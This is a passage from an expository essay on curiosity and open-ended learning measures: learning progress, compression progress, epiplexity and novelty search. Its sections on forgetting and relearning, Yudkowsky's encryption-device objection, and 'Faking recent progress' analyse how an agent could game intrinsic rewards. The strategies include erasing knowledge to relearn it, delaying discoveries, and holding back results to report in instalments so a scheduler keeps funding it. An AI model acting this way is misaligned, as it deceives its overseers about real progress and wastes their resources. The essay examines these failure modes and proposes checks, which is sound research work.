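| 20 | 90% | 90.0% | 78.5% | 11.5 points |

The estimate peaks one round after the robot has stopped improving, and 15 rounds later it is still a quarter of its peak. A slower average lengthens this lag, but a faster one makes the estimate more sensitive to luck.

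Luck affects the score if the system uses the size of the difference and ignores its sign, as Kanitscheider and colleagues did. Suppose another task is to guess ten coin tosses per round. The robot is right half the time on average, so the difference between the two averages is zero in the long run. But in any one round, luck pushes the difference above or below zero, by about 5.7 points on average. By round 27 the coins score higher than the latch, and they stay higher. With a thousand guesses per round, the average size of the difference falls to about 0.6 points. So this estimator can fail the noise test even though true learning progress passes it.

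Success rates also hide the first signs of learning on hard tasks. A rise from 1% to 5% may be a breakthrough, but it is only four points. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore transformed each average p before taking the difference, using a function of the form

f(p) = (1 − c)p / (p + c(1 − 2p)),

with a small constant c. With c = 0.1, a rise from 1% to 5% counts as 24 points and a rise from 91% to 95% as half a point. They combined this curriculum with a bonus for items the agent could not yet obtain reliably, and the two together worked far better than choosing items uniformly.

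None of these estimates depends on what the task is for. A thousand doors, each with its own arbitrary latch, would give the robot a thousand learning curves, and it would earn 940 bits from each because every latch, unlike the scratches, has a rule that explains many observations. Because tasks can be learnable but dull in this way, OMNI, a later system, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

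### Forgetting and relearning

As with information gain, whether an agent can profit from forgetting something and relearning it depends on how the measure counts the loss. If the history h stays the same while the compressor goes through versions p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, the total reward is

[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … + [C(pₙ₋₁, h) − C(pₙ, h)] = C(p₀, h) − C(pₙ, h).

When progress is summed over time, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total depends only on the first and last compressors. A learner therefore earns no net reward from a cycle that returns to the compressor it started with. It can earn reward from such a cycle if the designer sets negative progress to zero or takes its absolute value.

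| Reward for one cycle with the latch | Forgetting | Relearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −940 | +940 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0 | +940 | +940 |
| Absolute value | +940 | +940 | +1,880 |

Designers have a good reason to use the absolute value, because falling success on an old task means the agent is forgetting it and probably needs to practise it. This does little harm in a curriculum like the one for Minecraft, where the agent isn't rewarded for the score and so has no reason to forget on purpose. But if practising with the blocks makes a small network overwrite what it knows about the latch, and vice versa, the scheduler may alternate between the two tasks forever.

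Signed progress can also be exploited, because a real agent's history grows. Suppose the robot erases the latch's rule and loses 940 bits of reward. It then tries the latch another 1,000 times without knowing the rule, and its history now takes 2,000 bits to encode. Relearning the rule reduces this to 60 bits, so the robot receives a reward of 1,940 bits. It gains 1,000 bits over the whole cycle, whereas a robot that had kept the rule would have gained nothing from the new attempts.

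The robot does not even have to forget, since it can simply be slow. Noticing the common shape after five blocks earns it 2,000 bits, but noticing only after the thousandth earns it 499,500 for the same discovery. Rearranging Schmidhuber's definition shows why. Over a lifetime from time 0 to T,

total reward = C(p₀, h₀) + A − C(p_T, h_T),

where A adds up what each new observation cost when it arrived, using the compressor the agent had at the time. Apart from the fixed starting cost, the agent is paid for the difference between what its experiences cost on arrival and what they cost at the end. It does best with data that it cannot compress at first and can compress later.

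A designer could store the old compressors and reward the agent only when its current compressor beats the best of them on the current history. Erasing the rule of the latch would then bring no reward, but the agent could still get more reward by delaying a discovery. Schmidhuber's design limits delay because a separate algorithm improves the compressor and the agent chooses only its actions. But the agent can still put off the one experiment that would reveal a regularity until it has collected plenty of data that the regularity explains.

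Testing on only part of the history weakens the protection further. If the test covers only the last hundred observations, the robot can forget how the latch works without penalty while it plays with the blocks. When observations of the latch fill the test window again, the robot earns a reward for relearning the rule.

### A machine for making secrets

Schmidhuber gave his talk at the Singularity Summit, a 2009 conference on the future of AI. In the question session, AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with this goal would build encryption devices instead of doing science or making art. The devices would generate random secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the keys to the AI. The objection is part of Yudkowsky's wider case against trusting a powerful AI with a simple goal, which he makes in *Complex Value Systems are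 Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011).

The devices would rely on a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short key into a long sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Encrypting a string of zeros with such a generator produces the generator's sequence. Suppose a device uses a 128-bit key to produce a stream of 1,000,000 bits. The agent has to store the whole stream until it learns the key. It can then store the key and regenerate the stream, which saves 999,872 bits, over a thousand times its reward from the latch. The generator's program might take another 5,000 bits, but the agent has to store it only once. The next device uses a new key, so the agent can save almost a million bits again.

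The key contains 128 bits of information, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could gain no more than that from learning it, however long the stream. Compression progress gives a much larger reward because it measures how hard the data was for this agent to compress.

The first premise of the objection is that the agent cannot find the key by itself. In Steve Rayhawk's version, which Looks examines, a seed of n bits generates a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. If the measure of compression counts only program length and the agent can use almost any program, the objection fails. The agent can store a short opening piece of the sequence together with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. The sequence then has a short description from the start, so learning the seed saves nothing. If the measure also includes the logarithm of the running time, Looks calculates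 that learning the seed saves at most an amount proportional to log n.

Rayhawk's sequence is so long that printing it takes nearly as much time as searching for the seed. The two times differ more for the million-bit stream. Trying all the 128-bit keys adds about 135 bits to the total, and printing the stream adds about 20, so the reward for the key would be between 100 and 150 bits, which is poor compared with the latch. But these figures assume that the agent's old compressor already worked by trying every key. At a billion billion keys per second, that could take about ten trillion years. A real agent would have to store the million bits uncompressed, so it would earn the full reward when the key arrived. Looks concedes this, since Schmidhuber's principle is intended for agents with limited computing power.

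The agent must also be able to use the key. Most curious agents built so far would fail here, because a small network trained to predict the next image will not learn a cipher even if the key is written on the screen. An agent that can write and run programs would have no difficulty. So the measure looks safer in experiments with weak agents than it would be with strong ones. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk by Yudkowsky, makes the general point with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The goal works well if the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but stops working when the robot has more options.

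If the agent chose the key itself, the choice is in its stored history and a good compressor has nothing left to save. Yudkowsky's devices avoid this problem by generating the keys internally. The agent knows that it will get the key later, but this does not help it compress the stream now. The agent gets a reward of nearly a million bits if the device shows the stream before the key. If the key comes first, the agent can compress the stream as it arrives and gets almost no reward, even though it ends up knowing exactly the same things.

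The formula for lifetime reward limits how much more reward the real world could offer than the secret-making device. A compressor can always store new data as it is, so no observation takes up more bits on arrival than its raw length. An agent that starts with an empty history therefore cannot earn more bits of reward than it receives through its senses. Once the agent has the generator's program, the device yields more than 99.9% of that maximum, so no scientific discovery could yield over 0.1% more from the same amount of data. Ordinary experience yields far less, because much of it is predictable on arrival and much of the rest is noise that stays incompressible. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits per second over a lifetime. At that rate, a device would fill the agent's senses for ten seconds, reveal its key and start again.

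Boredom does not prevent this. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, one commenter argues that efficient optimisers do show boredom while they explore mostly unknown territory, and that exploring a galaxy would keep them busy for a very long time. An agent driven by compression progress does get bored with streams it has already decoded, but it can keep making new ones to decode by changing the key.

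Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the subject but does not report an answer from him. Schmidhuber's framework allows a designer to add external reward to the intrinsic kind, for example by summing the two. This would keep the agent at useful work only if the external reward were large enough to compete with a million bits every ten seconds. Under the framework, an agent should also turn away from data that takes more resources to make compressible than other data does. That would favour the devices, which take few resources to run.

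Schmidhuber's 1997 system has a more promising design, in which two modules propose small programs as experiments and bet on the outcomes. The loser pays the winner, and either module may decline a bet. A module that kept losing money on encrypted streams should learn to refuse such bets. Because money only moves between the modules, they cannot increase their combined total by making secrets. These are inferences from the design, and the 1997 experiments did not test them. A module could still profit from knowing an arbitrary fact that its opponent wrongly expected to predict.

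Looks proposes to weight compression progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on books or images of human faces counts but progress on pseudorandom streams does not. He admits that this is less elegant, and it requires someone to choose the weights in advance. The weighting also gives the agent a reason to disguise its secrets as highly weighted data. For example, if faces count, a device could use a 128-bit key to draw a million synthetic faces, each with its own arbitrary details, and then reveal the key.

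## Predicting where progress remains to be made

Suppose the robot leaves its room and finds a corridor of a thousand doors, each with its own mechanism. Some mechanisms are simple, some are broken and open at random, and some follow a rule that would take a year to work out. The robot can use compression progress to measure how much it learned from a door it has already worked on, but not to choose which door to try next.

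Herrmann and Schmidhuber see a serious drawback in information gain, learning progress and compression progress, because all three are known only after the learner has trained, whereas an open-ended system has to choose what to train on beforehand. Training on everything to see what works would take far too much computation. They therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress, which is close to the everyday sense that there is more to find out.

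One could train a second model to predict progress, but the correct predictions change as the learner learns, and a single training example for the second model may require a whole training run. It is also hard to tell which items in a large batch of data improved the learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask more generally whether past progress on an object predicts further progress, whatever the object is about.

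### Measuring what is in a string

Their answer uses four quantities from algorithmic information theory, which treats any object as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

K(x) = min {|p| : U(p) = x},

where U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have a very low complexity. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, but no program can calculate K for every string.

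The time-bounded version, Kʳ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. For example, x could be a row of 10,000 black and white cells, produced by applying a simple rule a million times to a row with one black cell. A program that stores the final row is about 10,000 bits long and finishes quickly. A program that stores the rule and the starting row might be only 300 bits long, but it has to update 10,000 cells a million times. If there is no shortcut, Kʳ(x) is about 10,000 until r reaches ten billion, and then falls to 300.

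Logical depth measures this running time directly. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) defines the depth of x as the shortest running time among programs of length K(x) + b, where b is a small allowance. The row of cells has a depth of about ten billion steps. Static is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a blank wall is shallow too. The allowance matters because a slightly longer program can be much faster. For some strings, increasing b by one bit reduces the depth by more than any computable function of their length can bound.

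Sophistication measures, in bits, how much structure a string x has. A two-part description of x specifies a finite set A that contains x, then gives the position of x within A. This takes K(A) + log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of strings in A. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(A) for which this total is close to K(x). For a frame of static, A can be the set of all frames, which takes few bits to specify, so the frame's sophistication is close to zero.

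Sophistication can leave out things that look like structure, such as the 500-bit shape shared by the thousand blocks in the pile. If that shape follows no rule, a short program can specify the set of all piles of identical blocks with random scratches. This pile is a typical member of that set, so the shape counts as noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that strings with high sophistication exist but nobody can identify one. A theorem of Chaitin's rules out proving that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

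### Profiles and drops

Herrmann and Schmidhuber judge a new object in context by appending it to the learner's compressed history. A random object adds bits that can't be compressed away. Other objects may contain patterns of their own. The most interesting objects are those that shorten the description of the old history or that the old history helps to explain.

They then plot Kʳ(x) against the running time r. The curve starts near the length of x, since a program can always store x as it is, and ends at K(x). It drops where extra computation makes a shorter description possible. The curve for the row of cells has one large drop, at ten billion steps. An observer with limited computing time sees only the left part of the curve and has to guess whether it will drop again.

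Plotting the combined size of a neural network and its errors against training steps gives a rough version of this curve. A network that memorises its data adds about one bit to its weights for every bit of error it removes, so the total stays level. If it finds a regularity that explains many examples, the total drops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the large assumption that a well-tuned system stays close to the best possible curve.

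### The chance of another drop

Their main result concerns the stagnation length, the effort spent since the last drop. Let m̂ be the effort at which the last drop occurred, t the effort spent so far and k̂ the length of the best description found. Then

P(another drop) = 2^(−(t − m̂) + O(log n)),

where n is the length of x and O(log n) stands for terms that grow no faster than the logarithm of n. Apart from those terms, each further bit of stagnation halves the chance. After ten bits it is about a thousandth of what it was.

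The result comes from counting strings. If a string's last drop occurs at effort m and leaves a description of k bits, about m of these bits describe structure and the other k − m are random, so roughly 2^(k − m) strings share that profile. About 2^(k̂ − m̂) strings fit the observed curve and never drop again. Strings that do drop again have m ≥ t and k < k̂, so there are only about 2^(k̂ − t) of them. Dividing the second count by the first gives 2^(−(t − m̂)).

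The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect the chance of another, provided that each drop is larger than the logarithmic terms. If there is another drop, it will probably come soon after the point already reached. Up to logarithmic terms, the chance of a drop within the next Δ bits of effort is 1 − 2^(−Δ) times the overall chance, so the next bit covers half of the overall chance and the next three bits cover seven eighths.

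Because of those terms, the formula gives a trend for long stagnation but no usable probability for a particular task. For a string of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so a factor of 2^(O(log n)) could be a million or a million squared.

### What kind of world produced the string

The calculation also needs a prior, which is the probability of each string before the observer has seen any of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, which they explain with a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program and the computer prints the string, which favours strings with short programs. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

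Suppose the best description so far is 41 bits longer than the cutoff, so k̂ − t = 41. The algorithmic prior makes another drop more likely than the length prior does by a factor of about

k̂ − t − 1 = 40.

It also predicts a larger drop. Under the length prior, most of the strings that improve further improve only slightly, and the expected saving is 2 bits. Under the algorithmic prior, a string with a description of k bits has a weight of about 2^(−k). This cancels the growing number of strings at larger k and makes all final lengths between t and k̂ about equally likely. The expected saving is half of 41 bits, or 20.5. The ratio of expected progress is therefore

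40 × 20.5 / 2 = 410.

| Prior | Chance of another drop, relative to the length prior | Expected saving if there is one | Expected progress, relative to the length prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Algorithmic | about 40 | 20.5 bits | about 410 |
| Speed | almost 0 | 21 bits | almost 0 |

These ratios hold when the stagnation length is much larger than log n, so the chances they compare are tiny. After 30 bits of stagnation, ignoring the logarithmic terms, the chance is about one in a billion under the length prior and one in 27 million under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior gives the lowest chance because, under it, a fast program would probably have already revealed any shorter description.

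### Running every small program

The theory measures running time with the Busy Beaver function, BB(k), the largest number of steps that any k-bit program can run before it stops. An effort of t bits corresponds to BB(t) steps. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) uses the inverse of this function to turn astronomical running times into numbers that can be compared with program lengths and amounts of structure. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that, up to small changes in precision, a string's depth is the Busy Beaver function of its sophistication.

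But the function grows faster than any computable function. A short program can count up to a tower of exponents, so every computation a physical machine could finish probably falls within the first hundred bits or so of this scale. For long strings, the theory's error terms could be as large as that whole range.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the trend with ordinary running times on three simple systems that can each, in principle, carry out any computation. A 2-tag system repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, appends the symbols that a rule assigns to it and deletes the string's first two symbols. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven.

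| System | Programs | Approximate number | When a run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | all rule sets with a combined length of up to 13 | 120 million | at a halting symbol |
| Rule 110 | all starting patterns of up to 25 bits on a ring of 512 cells | 34 million | when any state repeated |
| Brainfuck | all programs of up to 11 instructions | 2.3 billion | when the program stopped |

They gave up on any program still running after 100,000 steps. They could draw a profile for an output when several programs with different running times produced it. They then measured how much shorter the output's description would still become, given the time since it last shortened. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as that time grew, and it was greatest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, more progress remained than theory predicted, especially for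 Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

So the trend does not depend on Busy Beaver time. But these programs are tiny, and the researchers found the best descriptions by trying every possible one. A neural network working on mathematics searches a far larger space badly, and its curve could stay flat for reasons unrelated to the data.

The choice of prior is also open to doubt. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that in some domains the whole history of progress matters. Weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set seem to reveal new regularities at one scale after another, so a long run of discoveries there should be a better sign of further progress than any of the three priors implies. A mathematician might also recognise a promising problem from its content before making any progress on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using content amounts to choosing a more specific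 prior, and that the curve is the only universal signal for an agent that knows nothing about the domain. That seems right, but it means that in practice predictions would depend mostly on the specific prior.

### Recent progress or large progress

This differs from the usual way of choosing tasks. The Minecraft curriculum, for example, gave most practice to the items on which the agent's success rate had recently changed most. Suppose the robot saved 940 bits on its latch a while ago and 200 bits on another door just now. If both savings fall within the period used to measure progress, a rule based on size sends the robot back to the latch. On Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account, it should stay with the other door, because if the latch has stagnated for ten bits longer, its chance of another saving is about a thousand times lower.

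The difference is smaller in practice, since methods based on size also ignore old progress. A rule based only on recency is more vulnerable to luck. If the robot guesses ten coin tosses per round, it beats its previous score in about 41% of rounds, so its last "improvement" is usually recent. Measuring progress in bits saved on the same data avoids this problem. So does tracking how recently the robot made *substantial* progress, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend, though this brings size back into the rule as a threshold.

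### Structure that a limited observer can find

A profile shows how long the shortest program takes to run, which may be far less than the time needed to find it. For example, an encryption device's output has a short program that runs quickly, so its profile drops almost at once, but in practice a learner without the key would never find that program.

Epiplexity is a measure of structure designed for observers with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that can sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps. For random data X, the best of these is

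P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] },

the one that minimises the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, and the remainder, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity counts the bits of structure that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy counts what still looks random to it.

Uniform noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. The sequence 0101… also has almost none. For the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with an unknown key, Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all the bits count as random and almost none as structure, if the observer's running time is polynomial in the output's length. The thousand blocks have at most about 500 bits of epiplexity, plus a small constant, because the scratches count as random.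 Epiplexity therefore does well on the noise and trivial-variation tests.

Finzi and colleagues also estimate this quantity by training a neural network and adding up how many more bits each new example takes when it arrives than it would take under the final network. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per example to 3 over 1,000 examples and then stays there, the area is 1,000 bits. The sum resembles an agent's lifetime reward for compression progress, except that it does not subtract the size of the model. They describe this estimate as crude and also give a more rigorous one, which is typically two to ten times slower.

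Researchers tested the idea by training language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row in a cellular automaton after 48 updates. Under Rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result. Under Rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was effectively random to them. Under Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its output.

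More computing power can reduce the amount of structure a model needs to learn. In another experiment with Rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. Above a certain computing budget, these models suddenly did better and their epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule. The other models had to learn the moving patterns the rule produces and how these collide.

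The results on ordinary data are encouraging but limited. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first made prediction harder and gave higher epiplexity. Models trained on this order matched the others on chess puzzles and were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. In a comparison of text, chess and small images, text had the most epiplexity, while over 99% of the information in the images was random.

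One method of selecting training data favours the sources on which a model's loss is falling fastest. In an earlier study, models of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way performed better on other tasks than those trained with ordinary sampling. Finzi and colleagues found that the method also selected data with higher epiplexity. This supports ranking data by the size of recent progress, at least for sources from which the model still has much to learn.

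Epiplexity does not solve the problem of choosing in advance, because estimating it normally requires a training run. Finzi and colleagues extrapolate to larger runs using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. These forecasts work for large text or image datasets, where loss falls smoothly, but would probably miss a sudden discovery. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful for any particular task.

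Epiplexity also leaves one version of the manufactured-puzzle test unresolved. A new key adds no epiplexity, but a new rule like Rule 54 can add a lot, and an agent could keep inventing such rules forever. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the structure in simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Counting only the structure that remains given everything the agent knows would therefore remove some of the reward for self-made worlds, but not if the agent deleted the code or the code took too long to run.

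### Can a language model tell where to look?

A language model might be able to predict progress from general knowledge, without a formal measure. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AutoResearch, a task set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and checks how many bits per byte the trained model needs to encode unseen text, where fewer is better.

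Codex, a coding agent, had its full record of experiments and instructions to reflect on what each one had shown. It formed hypotheses, removed components to see which ones mattered and repeated runs to estimate the noise. The score fell from about 1.069 to 1.010 as it enlarged the network, then to 0.991 when it added a low-compute memory for short sequences of text, and to 0.959 when it shrank the rest of the network. The agent then spent roughly 500 of its 875 experiments on small adjustments and finished at about 0.956.

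The full system reached 0.93421. It combines a language model that proposes changes with a statistical model, called a surrogate, that learns from the results. For each candidate x, the surrogate gives an expected score μ(x), with higher values being better, and an uncertainty σ(x). The system can then choose the candidate with the highest

a(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where β determines how much it values uncertainty. In a separate comparison, this rule did better than choosing by expected score alone, which worked well early on and then stalled. Yu and colleagues conclude that the language model could propose good changes but had "no calibrated estimate of where improvement is likely".

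The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not fully rule out other explanations. The agent working alone started from about 1.069, whereas the main comparison started from 1.0069, and the agent also followed its own instructions for reflection. Each score comes from a single long search. The surrogate predicts progress towards a fixed score that somebody else chose, which is easier than predicting which questions are worth asking.

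The full system's run also shows a danger in giving up after stagnation. Its score improved, levelled off and improved again once the language model had added new kinds of changes to the search. A system that counted only the time since its last improvement might have abandoned the task during the plateau. A flat curve can mean that progress requires a different way of describing the problem.

### Faking recent progress

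If a scheduler gives computing time to whichever project improved most recently, an agent that wants to keep its project alive has a reason to hold back results so it can show progress later. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not discuss agents that benefit from appearing to make progress.

Suppose the scheduler drops a project after ten rounds without progress. An agent that reports a saving of 940 bits all at once gets ten more rounds. If it reports the same saving in 47 parts of 20 bits, one just before each deadline, it gets 470. A rule that allotted rounds in proportion to the bits saved would give the same total either way, so a rule based on recency is easier to exploit here than one based on size. If the scheduler counted only savings of at least 200 bits, the agent could report at most four parts and get 40 rounds.

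An agent can also build an object that keeps yielding progress. The main result assumes that the string comes from one of the priors, under which strings with long series of drops are rare. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that every valid profile has strings that follow it closely, and an agent that makes its own strings can choose one of these. It could build a chain of locked boxes with codes of 20 bits, 21 bits and so on, each holding the key to a long encrypted stream. Each box takes about twice as long to open as the one before and brings a large saving. The last success is always fairly recent relative to the effort spent, so an agent following the rule would keep going on to the next box. Trying every code up to 40 bits would take over two trillion attempts and teach the agent nothing about the world outside the boxes.

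The scheduler could count progress only on data that the agent did not produce, which would rule out the boxes. To detect held-back results, it could give the same data and the same computing time to an independent learner. If that learner finds the 940 bits immediately, the agent may have held them back to report in instalments. But this check doubles the computing time, and it works only if the second learner is about as capable as the first.

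## Novelty without an objective

Novelty search needs no model of the world, unlike all the measures described so far, which score changes in a model's predictions or in the length of its encoding. It compares each candidate's behaviour with that of earlier candidates and favours the candidates whose behaviour differs most. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed it because rewarding a search for getting closer to its goal can stop the search from ever reaching that goal.

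### Deception

Suppose the robot has to reach a lamp on the other side of a long wall, and its score is how close to the lamp it finishes. At first, it scores highest by driving straight up to the wall. The only gap is ten metres to the left, and driving towards it takes the robot further from the lamp and lowers its score. A search that builds only on the highest-scoring attempts will stay at the wall.

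In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, usually measures closeness to the goal. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart, so they have to push their fingers further in before they can get free.

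Researchers had tried many remedies for misleading objectives, such as keeping the population varied or setting a series of easier goals. Lehman and Stanley object that a varied population is still selected by a score that leads away from the goal, and that a designer can set good intermediate goals only by knowing the route in advance. People are less likely to know the route to a more ambitious goal.

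### How novelty search works

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) replaced fitness with novelty and left the rest of the evolutionary algorithm almost unchanged. They used novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, the intermediate results that can lead to better ones.

The algorithm first runs each candidate and records its behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that describes what the candidate did. For a robot, this could be the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The algorithm then compares the descriptor with those in the archive and in the current population. The novelty of candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ:

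ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ).

If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, ρ_min, the candidate enters the archive. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation.

For example, suppose the archive holds the stopping places (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 0), in metres. The goal is at (0, 3), behind a wall. Let k = 2 and ρ_min = 2, and ignore the current population for simplicity. Two new candidates stop at (1, 1) and (4, 3), and a third stops at (4, 2) one round later.

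| Candidate | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Novelty | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| (4, 3) | 3.00 and 4.24 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| (4, 2), one round later | 1.00 and 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.12 |

A fitness-based search would select (1, 1), but novelty search selects (4, 3) and adds it to the archive. If the only way round the wall passes through (4, 3), novelty search has kept a stepping stone that a fitness-based search would have discarded. The third candidate would have scored 2.80 a round earlier, but it scores only 1.50 now that (4, 3) is in the archive, so the search shifts to other areas.

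Novelty search can only vary the candidates it has and measure what they do, because nobody knows in advance which changes would lead to an unexplored region. Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why it should not wander forever. First, many candidates do the same thing, so there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. Second, once the search has used up the simple behaviours, only more complex ones are new. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways before it has to stay upright to do anything different. They combine novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so the simple behaviours tend to come first.

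### Mazes and a walking robot

The main experiments put a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a neural network controlled its movements. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT that differed only in how they scored candidates. The first used fitness, which was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. The second used novelty, with the robot's final position as the descriptor. The third gave every candidate a random score.

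| Maze | Score | Successful runs | Mean evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Fitness | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the hard maze, following the goal was no better than selecting parents at random. (A later passage in the same paper reports four successes for fitness-based search in this maze, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The random runs also show that novelty search does more than relax the pressure to improve.

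The second task was to make a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. The robot could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. Over 50 runs of each method, the robots walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

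The walking result is weaker evidence than the maze result. Lehman and Stanley did not include random selection, and the novelty runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. The descriptor also included the robot's position every second, whereas fitness used only the total distance. They considered this fair because a fitness function that used the extra information would have favoured a particular style of walking. The extra information may still explain some of the advantage of novelty search.

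They also warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

### Stepping stones that look like something else

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument from mazes to science, education and society. Ambitious achievements depend on stepping stones that rarely resemble the final result, so anyone who judges intermediate results by their resemblance to the goal will discard the ones that matter. The book recommends collecting interesting results for their own sake instead.

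The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its brightness. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the program produced variations. They could publish the result for anyone to continue from. According to the University of Central Florida, where Stanley then worked, he once started from another user's alien face, hoping to breed more aliens, and ended up with a car (UCF, 2015). In his slides for *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley generalises that the stepping stones to a final product almost never look like it.

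Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that Picbreeder users published over 7,500 pictures in three years and evolved 88.1% of them from earlier ones. The average picture took 151 generations of selection, though a single session lasted only about 20 generations. Most of the top-rated pictures did not come from top-rated parents.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested what happens when a Picbreeder discovery becomes a goal. They ran the same algorithm with each of six published pictures as the target, but selected candidates automatically by how closely they matched it. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. For the two simplest pictures, 14 and 11 runs produced a close enough match, and for an eye, only one did. No run produced a close enough match for a warped pattern, a butterfly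 or a skull.

People had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, about 1,100 in total, whereas each failed run examined 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that rewarded resemblance to a skull would have rejected them. A better way of comparing pictures would not have helped, and might have given them even lower scores. Even the successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals, because the search had patched together small improvements instead of finding a regularity such as symmetry.

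This is good evidence that resemblance to a target is a poor guide through this particular space, but weaker evidence for abandoning goals. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as the target after people had found it, and nobody had asked for a skull beforehand. Producing one of the many pictures that people would find striking is much easier than producing a particular one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and suggest judging Picbreeder by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures. That is a reasonable standard for an open-ended system, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular picture.

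Picbreeder's users were not doing novelty search, either. They chose pictures by taste, and some of them had short-term goals, as Stanley did with his aliens. Ten people, about 2% of registered users, published over half of the top-rated pictures. So Picbreeder supports human judgement of what is interesting at least as much as it supports a distance formula. (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, a 2026 paper, replays Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people.)

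The ratings are also hard to interpret. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture (0.37 against 0.09), but about four times as many users had continued from them, partly because the site displayed them on its front page. Their success may therefore reflect this attention more than their promise as parents. Pictures with more generations behind them were not reliably rated higher (the correlation was only 0.088).

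### What the descriptor leaves out

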